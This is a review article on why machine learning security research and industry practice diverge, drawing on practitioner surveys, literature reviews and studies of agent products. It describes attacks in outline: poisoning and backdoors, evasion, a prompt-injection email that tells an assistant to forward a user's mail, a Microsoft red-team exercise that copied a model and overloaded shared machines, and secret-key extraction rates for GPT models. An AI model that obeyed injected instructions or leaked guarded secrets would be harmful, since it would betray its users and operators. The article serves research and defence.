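# Industry-academic partnerships and shared production data in machine learning security

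## The gap between machine learning security research and practice

In machine learning (ML), a program learns to make decisions from data instead of following rules written by a person. Email providers use it to filter spam, and security companies use it to detect malicious software. ML security, also called adversarial machine learning, studies how people attack such programs and how to defend them. The field goes back about twenty years and has grown very large. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), reports more than 11,354 papers in the field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

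Much machine learning security research uses public benchmarks, which are standard datasets that anyone can download. The programs that criminals attack run inside companies, where few outsiders can see them. Researchers and security staff therefore understand the problem quite differently. A frequent proposal for closing this gap is for companies to share their systems and data with researchers, and for practitioners to take part in the research.

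### Attacks and threat models

Evasion means getting a malicious input past a detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2022 case in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face check of ID.me, an identity verification service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment benefits fraud.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often with an algorithm, so that a model gets it wrong. In one well-known experiment, researchers placed black and white stickers on road signs and caused an image classifier to misread them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, define the term formally. Take a model M and an input x whose true label is y. The attacker adds a perturbation ε to obtain x′ = x + ε. This is an adversarial example if three conditions hold:

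- x′ still has the true label y;
- M(x) = y, so the model was right about the original;
- M(x′) ≠ y, so the model is wrong about the altered version.

The first condition matters because if ε turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the model would be right to label it a dog. To find a suitable ε, researchers usually compute a gradient, which measures how much the model's error changes when each part of the input changes slightly, and then change the input in the direction that increases the error most. Attackers can do this directly if they can see inside the model. Otherwise, they must estimate the gradient by sending many inputs and observing the outputs, or build a substitute model and hope that an attack on it also works on the original. Wearing a wig requires none of these steps, which is why the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues is titled "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients".

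Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves later. Around 2016, attackers ran several campaigns that sent Gmail millions of emails to corrupt its spam classifier and let other malicious messages through. The method works only if the classifier keeps learning from the mail it receives.

Prompt injection targets language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The attacker puts instructions in text the model will read, so that the model follows them. For example, if an assistant reads a user's email, a stranger with no access to the assistant can send the user a message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to an outside address. The assistant may comply because it receives instructions and data through the same channel.

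These attacks make sense only in light of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Apruzzese and colleagues divide threat models in the usual way, into goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. In the Gmail case, the attackers wanted to deliver malicious mail, knew that the filter kept learning, could send mail in bulk, and used that ability to flood the filter. Researchers often assume that attackers know far more than this, up to having a complete copy of the model. Vassilev and colleagues defend the assumption as a way to test a system against the worst possible adversary. A company with a limited budget may care more about the adversaries it is likely to face.

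A Twitter exchange from July 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, shows how far apart these starting points can be. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained why adversarial examples were not the team's first priority. Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that searching for them could still reveal blind spots. Konstantin Berlin, the head of the team, answered that computing an adversarial example takes an attacker much less effort than engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common mark. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Biggio responded that the research had only aimed to show that certain designs were much less secure than others, not to defeat a full antivirus product.

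Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that both had a point but were discussing different attackers, since Berlin was thinking of mass campaigns and the papers mostly deal with subtle, targeted attacks. That seems right, but it doesn't settle Berlin's bet, and an outside researcher could not settle it without seeing how the Sophos product works.

### Models, systems and who can see them

An ML model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction or text. An ML system also includes everything deployed around the model: input preprocessing, hand-written rules, other models, human review and the response to a detection. In many network intrusion detectors, traffic that matches a known attack signature never reaches a model. Facebook's spam defence runs several layers of checks before the content classifiers that papers typically attack.

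Breaking the model may not be enough to break the system, and it is not always necessary. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that rescales images before an object recogniser sees them. The rescaled picture shows something different from the original, so the attack succeeds even though the model labels the rescaled picture correctly. Testing the model alone would have found no fault. Similarly, an attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about the preprocessing has only limited knowledge of the system.

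Apruzzese and colleagues sort ML systems by how much their users can see and do. Open systems have public source code. Their examples include OpenPilot, a driving assistance program, and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Closed systems are proprietary. Users can send inputs and observe outputs but cannot inspect the code or components. Google Translate is closed but free, while other closed services charge a fee or limit queries.

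Ordinary users of an invisible system cannot submit an input and see the output. An intrusion detector on an office network, for example, analyses the traffic that employees generate but sends its alarms to administrators, who may block a machine hours later or do nothing. An employee who loses the connection may not know that a detector exists, let alone which action triggered it. Invisibility depends on the observer, because administrators can configure the same system and may be able to read its code.

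Many attacks designed to work without inside knowledge of a system send hundreds of queries and use each reply to plan the next. An invisible system may send no reply, or a late and misleading one. Closed systems do reply, but the replies may not reveal the cause of an error. Two researchers found that small changes to characters made Google Translate produce wrong translations, but they could not determine whether the fault lay in the model or in the preprocessing, and the remedy depends on which it was.

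### What production data are

Access to a system also gives access to its production data, the records it makes in real use. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) draws on the ML platforms of Uber and Google to compare how researchers and companies work, which gives an idea of the range of these records. In a typical research setup, one person works on a fixed dataset on one machine, runs each step by hand, and finishes with a trained model and a report. In production, the data keep arriving, and automated components check, prepare and label them. These components also retrain the model, compare the new version with the old one on a small share of live traffic, and then monitor its performance.

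Those steps leave behind raw inputs, the features computed from them, labels, successive versions of the model with their test results, and monitoring logs. A security product adds alerts, analysts' verdicts on doubtful cases, records of actions taken against suspected attackers, and incident reports.

Researchers can measure the base rate, the share of real inputs that are attacks, only from production records. If one message in ten thousand is malicious, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred will produce about a hundred false alarms for every real attack, although it could look excellent on a benchmark that is half attacks. Researchers also need production records to measure drift, the change over time in the inputs or attacks that a system receives, because a fixed dataset covers only one moment. Bitton and colleagues note that researchers seldom consider retraining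 or monitoring.

Companies have reasons to keep production data private. It often contains personal information and commercial secrets. It can also help an attacker. Bitton and colleagues list access to training data, labels and validation data among the capabilities that make attacks possible. Academics also struggle to reach practitioners, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe as a significant barrier. A partial solution is for companies to release datasets derived from production data after filtering or anonymising the records, though this removes some of what made them informative.

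The problem affects operators as well as academics. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a "visibility gap" in which researchers assume that people can inspect the data and models, but infrastructure operators often depend on AI that a vendor controls. In those cases, an agreement between a university and the operator would not give either of them access to the system.

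### The divide in 2021

Practitioners had complained about the gap between research and practice before Apruzzese and colleagues wrote about it. In February 2021 Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, gave a talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference titled *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021). In the abstract, Anderson contrasted more than 2,300 research papers from six years with a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies reported that they were not equipped to protect their ML models. Anderson named three gaps: ML models received little security attention outside full-scale security products, most organisations that did worry about them did not know how to begin, and academic tools and techniques often failed to meet business needs.

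According to Dark Reading's news report on the talk, *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, Anderson contrasted the papers' usual demonstration, a picture of a tabby cat that a model misidentifies, with the daily work of security staff. He said they were dealing with ransomware, phishing, software updates and leaked cloud passwords, and that they wondered how the cat was relevant to their work.

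Anderson also described an exercise in which a Microsoft red team, a group that attacks its own company's systems to find weaknesses, targeted an internal service that used ML to assign cloud workloads to physical machines. The team started with valid credentials, assuming a real intruder could get some by phishing. It found that anyone could read the training data and key parts of the data collection process, and used these to build a rough copy of the model. With the copy, it searched offline for resource requests that would overload a machine, to avoid triggering monitoring. It then logged in through a different account, made those requests and ran demanding tasks on the resulting virtual machines, which denied service to other users of the same hardware.

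Anderson concluded that ordinary measures such as access control were still the most important protection for ML systems. The exercise supports this, since tighter read permissions would have stopped the team from copying the model the way it did. It also partly supports the academics, because the team found its damaging requests by attacking a substitute model, a standard technique in the literature. One exercise at one company does not show how often real attackers use either method.

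The conversation continued at a seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, in July 2022. Participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess", according to the slides for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a paper that grew out of those discussions. Anderson was one of its six authors, four of whom worked at companies, so the paper was an example of the collaboration it recommends.

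### From a finding to a measured effect

Research translation is the process of turning a finding into a defence, tool or practice that people use on real systems. It can be divided into five steps, illustrated here with the email assistant. First, a researcher shows that a hostile message can hijack the assistant. Second, the company that makes the assistant must recognise the problem as worth spending money on. Third, someone must build a defence that stops the attack without making the assistant slow or useless. Fourth, the company deploys the defence. Fifth, someone measures whether successful attacks became rarer and whether the defence was the cause.

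Most evidence covers only one of these steps. Paper counts reflect findings, and surveys can show whether practitioners recognise a problem. Download counts show interest in a tool but not whether it protects anything, and even a confirmed deployment does not show what effect it had.

Counts of published work can also misrepresent practice. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the papers cited in 16 reviews of the field and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to unequal standards, since an attack only has to break one model once, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against many attackers on many models. Zhang also notes that companies have little incentive to publish their defences, so the literature may understate how many are in use. The literature can also overstate the use of defences.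 *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists academic defences that none of 21 production systems had adopted.

### The claim about access

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the gap between research and practice would shrink if researchers had easier access to production-grade ML systems. They say most real systems are closed or invisible, so researchers cannot learn how they work or build realistic imitations. Only a fifth of the 88 recent papers they reviewed included experiments on real systems. They accept that companies will not publish their systems in full and ask for more modest steps: bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, with clear rules for researchers; staff to handle research requests; and high-level diagrams of how a system fits together.

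This is a position, not a measured result. The low share of papers on real systems is consistent with a lack of access, but it does not show that access would change what companies do. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that economics drives security decisions, and a company that judges an attack unlikely may ignore it however realistic the demonstration. Zhang's account of publishing incentives also suggests that researchers with better access might simply produce more attacks. If access is the main obstacle, researchers who have it should study different threats from those who do not, and companies should adopt their results more often. If money or incentives matter more, good research from inside companies should also go unused.

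Measuring the effect of a defence generally requires production data, so the company that holds the data also decides which results become public. Successful partnerships are probably easier to find than failed ones. No single source solves this problem, but several kinds of evidence can each address part of it.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Step of translation |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys and interviews | Do practitioners regard attacks on ML as a problem? | Recognised problem |
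| Literature reviews | Which attackers, data and systems do researchers study? | Finding |
| Studies inside companies | Which attacks reach a deployed system, and what stops them? | Deployment, sometimes effect |
| Production-derived datasets | Do benchmark results hold on records from real use? | Finding |
| Public attack competitions | How do skilled people attack a system under set rules? | Finding |
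| Open-source tools | Do practitioners take up methods that researchers release as code? | Usable tool, sometimes deployment |
| Incident records | Which attacks caused harm, or could have done so but did not (near misses)? | Recognised problem |
| Access programmes | What may outsiders test and publish, and on what terms? | Conditions for all five steps |

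## What surveys and interviews of practitioners found

Anderson's 2021 figure, that almost 90% of organisations were not equipped to protect their ML models, matches the results of interviews a Microsoft team published a year earlier. For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Ten of the 28 worked in cybersecurity, and the others included healthcare providers, banks and government bodies.

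Kumar and colleagues write in their introduction that 25 of the 28 organizations lacked the right tools to secure their ML systems. Their detailed results give 22 of 25, also just under 90%, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. All 28 said AI security mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on ML looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that companies such as Google and Facebook had already hardened the free ML libraries they publish.

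Kumar and colleagues also asked which attack would do the most harm. Ten organisations chose poisoning, and six chose model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by sending it queries and recording the answers. Only two chose adversarial examples, although most academic work at the time dealt with such evasion attacks. The researchers suspected that respondents were thinking of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day of its launch in 2016.

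Boenisch, Battis and colleagues surveyed ML practitioners for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021) and found fairly low awareness of security and privacy. Later authors give the sample size as either 83 or 72. Awareness rose with years of ML work but not with level of education, which suggests that people who learn about these topics do so on the job.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups to find out what practitioners misunderstand. They asked participants to draw an ML project and mark where an attacker might strike. Participants often switched from discussing attacks on ML to discussing ordinary security. When asked about backdoors, which in ML are patterns planted in training data to trigger a chosen output later, one participant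 talked about malicious Python modules instead. Seven of the 15 doubted that an attacker would have the motive or the ability, and four said that ML security was someone else's responsibility.

However, these practitioners saw things that much of the research left out. Eleven described their project as a sequence of steps, and six pointed out that theirs contained several uses of ML. A participant who worked in cybersecurity had seen plenty of criminals commit semi-automated fraud by exploiting gaps in the AI or the processes around it, probably without having heard of adversarial ML.

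### Attacks that practitioners reported

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 139 people from at least 26 countries about real attacks. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented an AI system they worked with, but far fewer described an attack on ML when asked for details.

| What the 24 respondents described | Number |
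|---|---|
| An attack on ML | 5 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| Another attack not specific to ML, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to classify | 9 |

Even the five cases are doubtful. Two were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. That leaves three out of 139, or about 2%: job seekers who spammed a recruitment system, a vague report of ML systems retrained to give false outputs, and workers labelling training data who felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

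Respondents to the survey by Grosse and colleagues gave more mixed answers than "Why do so?", which is how Apruzzese and colleagues sum up the respondents' general view of defences. Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues asked for the most pressing security challenges. Respondents mentioned attacks on ML 21 times, ordinary security problems 35 times, and data problems such as leaks 52 times. About half thought an attack in the next year unlikely or very unlikely, while 17.2% thought it likely or very likely. The most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach their training data.

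Respondents who had experienced a circumvention, or expected one, reported more protective measures. Those who knew about attacks on ML also reported more measures and were more worried about attacks. Education may lead companies to act, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to learn about attacks.

### Why companies leave defences out

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers at length about the barriers to defending ML models in industry. Nearly half of the participants did not know about attacks on ML, only one had implemented a defence, and none monitored their models for attacks.

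Participants learned what their projects, employers and degrees required, which almost never included attacks on ML. Those who turned to research papers found them hard to follow and even harder to apply. Some held mistaken beliefs that left their systems exposed. One participant, whose company let clients query its models through a public interface, believed that attackers could use adversarial examples only after breaking into the company's internal systems.

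Company structure made things worse. The people who collected data, built models and worked on security often had little contact, and nobody was clearly responsible for handling the problem. Many participants said they would look for a defence inside the ML library or cloud service they already used, but none knew of one. A defence contractor was an exception because its team constantly faced hostile inputs, but it still had to persuade its data suppliers that the attacks were real.

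Few of these obstacles have much to do with researchers' access to production data. Better access might make papers easier to apply, but it would not give anyone at a company responsibility for protecting its models.

Participants also talked about money. One estimated that a proper defence would require three or four very expensive specialists. Some defences make a model less accurate, and another participant said that a bank would not accept this because accuracy affects its income. A simple calculation captures the reasoning. A defence pays for itself if

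c < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where c is its yearly cost, including any loss of accuracy, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a successful attack in a year without and with the defence, and L is the loss from an attack. Suppose an attack would cost a company $1 million and has a 1% chance of happening each year. A defence that halves the chance is worth at most $5,000 a year, which would not pay for one specialist, let alone four.

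In the Twitter exchange of July 2022, Konstantin Berlin of Sophos asked why the company should put adversarial examples first when many common attacks already got past detectors. By that argument, a defence is worth funding only if it prevents more harm than the same money would prevent elsewhere. Hardening the model would also add little to criminals' work if, as Berlin said, computing an adversarial example is the easy part of it. The quick block that Berlin had bet on would add more, because they would have to rewrite the program that generates their malicious files. A company can therefore understand the research, accept that its model is vulnerable and still have good reason to spend its money on something else.

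Such a block depends on a series of samples that analysts can compare, and someone who attacks a single valuable target does not provide such a series. The argument also assumes that the company notices the attacks that get through.

Another problem is that a vendor counting only its own losses may reject a defence its customers would have wanted. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a customer that buys a malware detector and then suffers a ransomware attack that evades it. The customer must either pay the ransom or recover its systems. The vendor may lose very little if its contract limits its liability, and it may even earn money by helping with the recovery.

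### What attackers can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined whether outsiders can do what researchers' threat models assume. They asked 271 practitioners what third parties could see and do in one of their AI projects, then compared the answers with the assumptions behind six widely studied types of attack.

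Every type of attack was possible against some of the respondents' systems, but the research papers often assumed that attackers had more access than they would in practice. Only 4.1% of respondents gave third parties the access needed for evasion with a full copy of the model. Evasion without a full copy was possible in 34.6% of cases.

The number of queries also differed. Of 11 attacks that work without inside knowledge, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Many more allowed no queries (36.5%), fewer than 100 or an unlimited number (about 16% each). An attack that needs 100 queries also works on a system that allows more, and about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks.

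In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning, the attacker altered 10 to 30% of the training data. Almost three quarters of respondents said that third parties could not access their training data. An attacker could still tamper with the public sources a company collects data from, but few respondents took 10 to 30% of their data from such sources. An attacker may have a better chance of planting a backdoor in a third-party model before a company obtains it, since nearly half of the respondents took such a model and trained it further.

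These answers describe the access that companies believe they give. The owners of the service that Microsoft's red team attacked might well have said that third parties had no access to their training data. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real exposure may be higher than their respondents reported.

Still, the survey points to an easy way for companies to cooperate with researchers. A company can tell them how many queries it allows, or what share of its training data is public, without releasing any production data.

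### Barriers on both sides

*Bridging the Gap* (Wan, Saxe and colleagues, 2024), a study from a neighbouring field, more directly supports the claim about access. It covers AI tools that find and repair flaws in ordinary software, not attacks on AI. Wan, Saxe and colleagues drew on half-hour interviews with ten practitioners and on their own experience. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, including Joshua Saxe, who had started the Twitter exchange while at Sophos.

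They identified three barriers that keep companies from adopting academic models:

- **Scope and priorities.** Companies want a tool that is extremely good at finding one serious kind of flaw. Researchers usually offer a single model for all kinds and report its overall performance.
- **Customisation.** Teams within one company write different code and follow different security standards, but academic models are hard to adapt. Wan and colleagues cite a review of 55 papers in which only about a quarter provided a public tool, and more than half of those tools had incomplete documentation.
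- **Cost.** Researchers often test on data in which half of the samples contain a flaw, although most real code is harmless. A company is unlikely to adopt a tool that raises ten false alarms for every moderate flaw it finds, because staff must check each one.

Academics lack real data and first-hand expertise. Companies record how their analysts found each flaw and what they decided, but fear that releasing these records would expose sensitive information. Researchers use synthetic data instead, and models trained on it perform much worse on real code. Researchers also base their designs on well-known open-source projects such as the Linux kernel, which may not resemble a company's private code. Wan and colleagues recommend anonymised data, controlled access to company environments, internships and joint research.

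The two sets of barriers are connected. A researcher who has never seen a company's mix of flaws is unlikely to know which ones to specialise in, or how much trouble a false alarm causes. But Wan and colleagues call their five barriers hypotheses, and their evidence comes from a small group of practitioners. They did not test whether academics with better data produce tools that companies adopt.

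### Whether priorities have changed

Apruzzese and colleagues were surprised at how little practitioners' views had changed between 2020 and 2022. There is little later evidence. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals and 15 students for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). Five of the professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in ML projects. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks, while a background in ML made no clear difference. With so few people and six statistical tests, some of these links could easily be due to chance.

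The academic participants in the comparison were students, mostly master's students, rather than researchers. They tried two exercises, one of which was to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would confuse one product with another. Afterwards, more of them saw ML and security as connected. This is useful evidence about teaching, but it does not show how the priorities of academics and companies differ.

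The study is also less current than its publication date suggests, because Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of the professionals at a conference in 2023. The 271 practitioners in the second survey by Grosse and colleagues answered between April and July of that year, and the team did not send the questionnaire to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. These studies therefore mostly show that practitioners gave machine learning security low priority before companies widely used agents built on language models. None of the studies is both large and recent enough to show whether companies now take prompt injection more seriously than they took adversarial examples.

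### Who answered and what they could know

People who agree to answer questions about ML security probably care about it more than most. Grosse and colleagues recruited some participants for their first survey from an online community for users of a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them. The survey may therefore overstate awareness. Mink and colleagues reduced this problem by recruiting on a freelancing site without mentioning security, though freelancers may not be typical either. Grosse and colleagues calculate a margin of error of about 6% for their second survey, but this calculation assumes a random sample, and they recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups.

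Confidentiality concerns keep some practitioners out of these studies. Bieringer and colleagues approached two large multinationals, but both refused after internal risk assessments, so their study covers only small companies. The organisations with the most to protect, and perhaps the most attacks to report, are probably the least likely to take part.

Answers about concern also need careful interpretation. In their first survey, Grosse and colleagues included an attack they had made up, in which training data deletes the model trained on it. Respondents rated it less concerning than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

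The hardest problem is that nobody can report an attack they did not notice. Suppose that a share a of respondents suffered an attack, that a fraction d of those noticed it, and that a fraction w of those who noticed were willing to report it. If nobody mistakes an ordinary fault for an attack, the survey will show a rate of

r = a × d × w

In the first survey by Grosse and colleagues, 3.6% of respondents reported an attack on ML, counting all five descriptions. If victims noticed and reported 90% of attacks, about 4% of respondents suffered one. If they noticed and reported only 10%, the true figure was 36%. The interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that the share noticed and reported could be low, since none of their participants monitored models for attacks. Respondents can also report incidents that were not attacks. One described something like a poisoning attack that had made a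 malware model worse, then explained that the cause was a badly configured filter.

In their second survey, Grosse and colleagues tried to estimate d by asking people how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers, on a scale from 1 to 100, formed a bell curve around 50, and the team concluded that this was too uninformative to use. A company could get a better estimate by attacking its own system and counting how many attempts its staff noticed.

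## What reviews of the research literature found

Research papers are public, so a reviewer can count which systems, data and attackers they cover, whereas surveys depend on what practitioners noticed and are willing to report. Apruzzese and colleagues did such a count for four leading security conferences. They selected the 88 papers on attacking ML or defending it against attacks, out of about 1,550 published there between 2019 and 2021. They excluded a few related topics, such as federated learning, in which many devices train a model together. Two members of the team separately read each paper and answered the same 12 questions about it, then compared their answers.

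### What the 88 papers studied

| Feature | Share of the 88 papers |
|---|---|
| Considered only deep learning | 89% |
| Used images | 63% |
| Dealt with evasion | 52% |
| Released source code | 51% |
| Did not mention cost | 27% |
| Experimented on real ML systems | 20% |
| Dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, but companies often use simpler methods such as decision trees, partly because they have years of records in database tables. Decision trees have no gradients, so some attacks in the literature do not work on them.

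Even the 20% figure is generous, because Apruzzese and colleagues counted any experiment on a widely used model, including free ones that anyone can download. Their full list shows 16 papers with a real system, ten of which tested at least one closed product. None of the papers tested an invisible system, which hides its output from ordinary users. The team notes that non-disclosure agreements usually protect such systems. Nearly 80% of the papers studied a single model with no other components, and this share hardly changed over the three years.

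Other habits changed quickly between 2019 and 2021. More than 75% of the 2019 papers used images, but only about half of the 2021 papers did. The share that released code rose from about a quarter to about two thirds, and the share that measured cost in some way from under 30% to over 60%. Poisoning also became a more popular topic in 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect this was a response to the Microsoft interviews of 2020, in which companies chose poisoning as the most harmful attack. If they are right, a short interview study changed what academics worked on without giving them any production data.

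The review also found that researchers were inconsistent in how they described an attacker's knowledge. A "white-box" attacker is supposed to know everything about the target, a "black-box" attacker nothing, and a "grey-box" attacker something in between. One team gave its attacker nearly full knowledge of the model but not of the training data, and called this grey-box. Another team called the same level of knowledge white-box. A third wrote that its attacker had no access to the model but could query it through an interface. A company reading these papers would struggle to tell whether its own system was exposed. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these labels and specifying, for each component of the system, how much the attacker knows and whether the attacker can read or change it.

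The review doesn't describe any of the 88 papers as wrong. It treats testing an image classifier as a legitimate experiment, but criticizes how many researchers chose that same experiment. The review covers only four conferences, which publish a small part of the field's research, and it ends before companies began selling agents built on language models.

### Evaluation pitfalls

Testing against a realistic target is not much use if the experiment is flawed. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined 30 papers from the previous decade that used ML for security tasks such as malware detection. It checked for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The 30 papers discussed only 22% of the mistakes found in them.

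The most common problem was sampling bias, in which the data do not represent what the system would encounter in use. It affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, which means training a model with information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. An example is training a detector on malware newer than the samples it later has to detect.

Arp and colleagues used an experiment on Android malware to show how much sampling bias can matter. Researchers often take apps from a large public collection that draws on many app stores. Most harmless apps in it come from Google Play, while apps that many virus scanners flag come mostly from Chinese stores. The team built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play, then added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. They trained and tested DREBIN, a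 well-known detector, on each dataset.

DREBIN missed about 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps with the Chinese malware and about 154 with malware from Google Play. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google Play, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store. Because most of the apps were harmless, accuracy, the share of all apps labelled correctly, fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, too small a drop to reveal the problem on its own.

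Research on language models has introduced new versions of these mistakes. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, roughly half of them about the security of language models and the rest about using them for security work. A team of 15 researchers checked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The most common was model ambiguity, meaning that a paper does not identify exactly which version of a model it tested. None of the papers with this pitfall mentioned it as a problem.

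Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.6% and 16.1% of attempts, so a paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could report either figure. Three versions of the newer GPT-4o leaked it in about 1% of attempts or fewer, which shows that findings from one model may not apply to others. The team calls the assumption that they do the "surrogate fallacy".

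Compression can also affect how often a model leaks the key. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. One copy of the open model CodeLlama leaked the key in 18% of attempts at full precision and in 70% after the strongest compression. A copy of Llama 2 from the same supplier showed no such increase, so a company can't know whether compression is safe or harmful without testing its own version.

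Access to production systems would help with some of these pitfalls but not all.

| Pitfall | Papers affected, at least partly | Would access help? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | 90% (Arp and colleagues) | Yes. Real records show what inputs look like. |
| Data snooping | 73% (Arp and colleagues) | Not much. Researchers decide how to separate training and test data. |
| Testing only in a laboratory | More than 50% (Arp and colleagues) | Yes. |
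| Model ambiguity | 86% (Evertz and colleagues) | Partly. Vendors must keep fixed versions available, and researchers must name them. |
| Data leakage, where a model may have seen the test data in training | 65%, including likely cases (Evertz and colleagues) | Partly. Vendors could reveal whether a benchmark was in the training data. |
| Surrogate fallacy | 47% (Evertz and colleagues) | Partly. Researchers could test the larger models that they write about. |

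A researcher with excellent production data could still snoop on the test set or choose a misleading measure. The percentages also call for some caution, because Arp and colleagues chose their 30 papers as representative examples, not at random, and more than half of the leakage cases in the later review were likely rather than confirmed. In those cases, the test data had been online before the model's training ended, but nobody outside the vendor could check whether the model had been trained on it.

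With agents, researchers must also decide which part of the system's behaviour to judge. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. They found that an agent can give a safe final answer after unsafe steps in its planning, memory or use of tools. They also argue that researchers should judge a defence by how much it adds to the safety already built into the model. Their own tests used two fairly small models, so the surrogate fallacy applies to those results too.

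### Research on agents compared with products

Unlike these reviews, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, by Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared papers directly with what companies sell. They collected 59 papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026, and sorted the ways people take part in an agent's security into five categories.

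| Mechanism | How it works | Papers | Production systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user sets which files, tools and networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 of 21 |
| Runtime approval | The agent stops and asks before it acts | 5 | 15 of 21 |
| Policy specification | Someone writes rules for what the agent may do | 13 | 14 of 21 |
| Trust labelling | Someone marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted, and the system tracks the labels | 8 | 0 |
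| Intent anchoring | The system checks the agent's actions against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

Wang, Li and Tian conclude that academics most heavily study trust labelling and intent anchoring, the two mechanisms that no company uses, but their own counts do not support this. Policy specification has by far the most papers, as many as those two mechanisms together, and two thirds of the production systems use it. Intent anchoring has no more papers than runtime approval, which 15 systems use. In their appendix, they describe policy specification as the category with the most academic work.

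Their sample also cannot show how much effort academics put into full automation, because they left out defences that involve no human. The tables for the five categories list only 30 different papers, so about half of the 59 are missing from them.

A narrower version of their claim is better supported. Researchers and companies both work on policies, but they write and enforce them differently. Most of the academic systems use a separate program to check each action against formal rules, which works even if an attacker has misled the model. Some products have such programs too, but several products also rely on a file of instructions in ordinary English, which a successful prompt injection can make the agent ignore. None of the 13 papers used this method or presented a system designed for ordinary users to write their own rules in plain language. A user without programming skills therefore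 tends to get the weakest protection, and researchers have done little to improve it.

Runtime approval is also neglected. Only five papers address it, although 15 of the 21 products use it. A coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times during one task, and users get tired of reading the requests. Many products let them click "always allow", which reduces the interruptions but permanently widens what the agent can do.

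### Threat models that count the cost

Apruzzese and colleagues propose a way to choose which attacks deserve attention. The usual advice is to imagine an attacker, simulate the attack and build a defence if the attack does serious damage. Apruzzese and colleagues also weigh the costs to the attacker and the defender at each step.

If a successful attack brings in B, succeeds with probability s and costs k to carry out, an attacker who wants money will try it only if

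s × B > k

The cost k includes equipment, queries, working time and the risk of getting caught. This comparison helps the defender estimate how likely an attack is. The earlier calculation of whether a defence pays for itself treated this likelihood as known.

An attacker who can get the same result more cheaply another way will do so, and defending against the more expensive attack then saves the company nothing. Researchers should therefore ask whether a simple rule would stop their new attack, and whether a real attacker would have any reason to use it.

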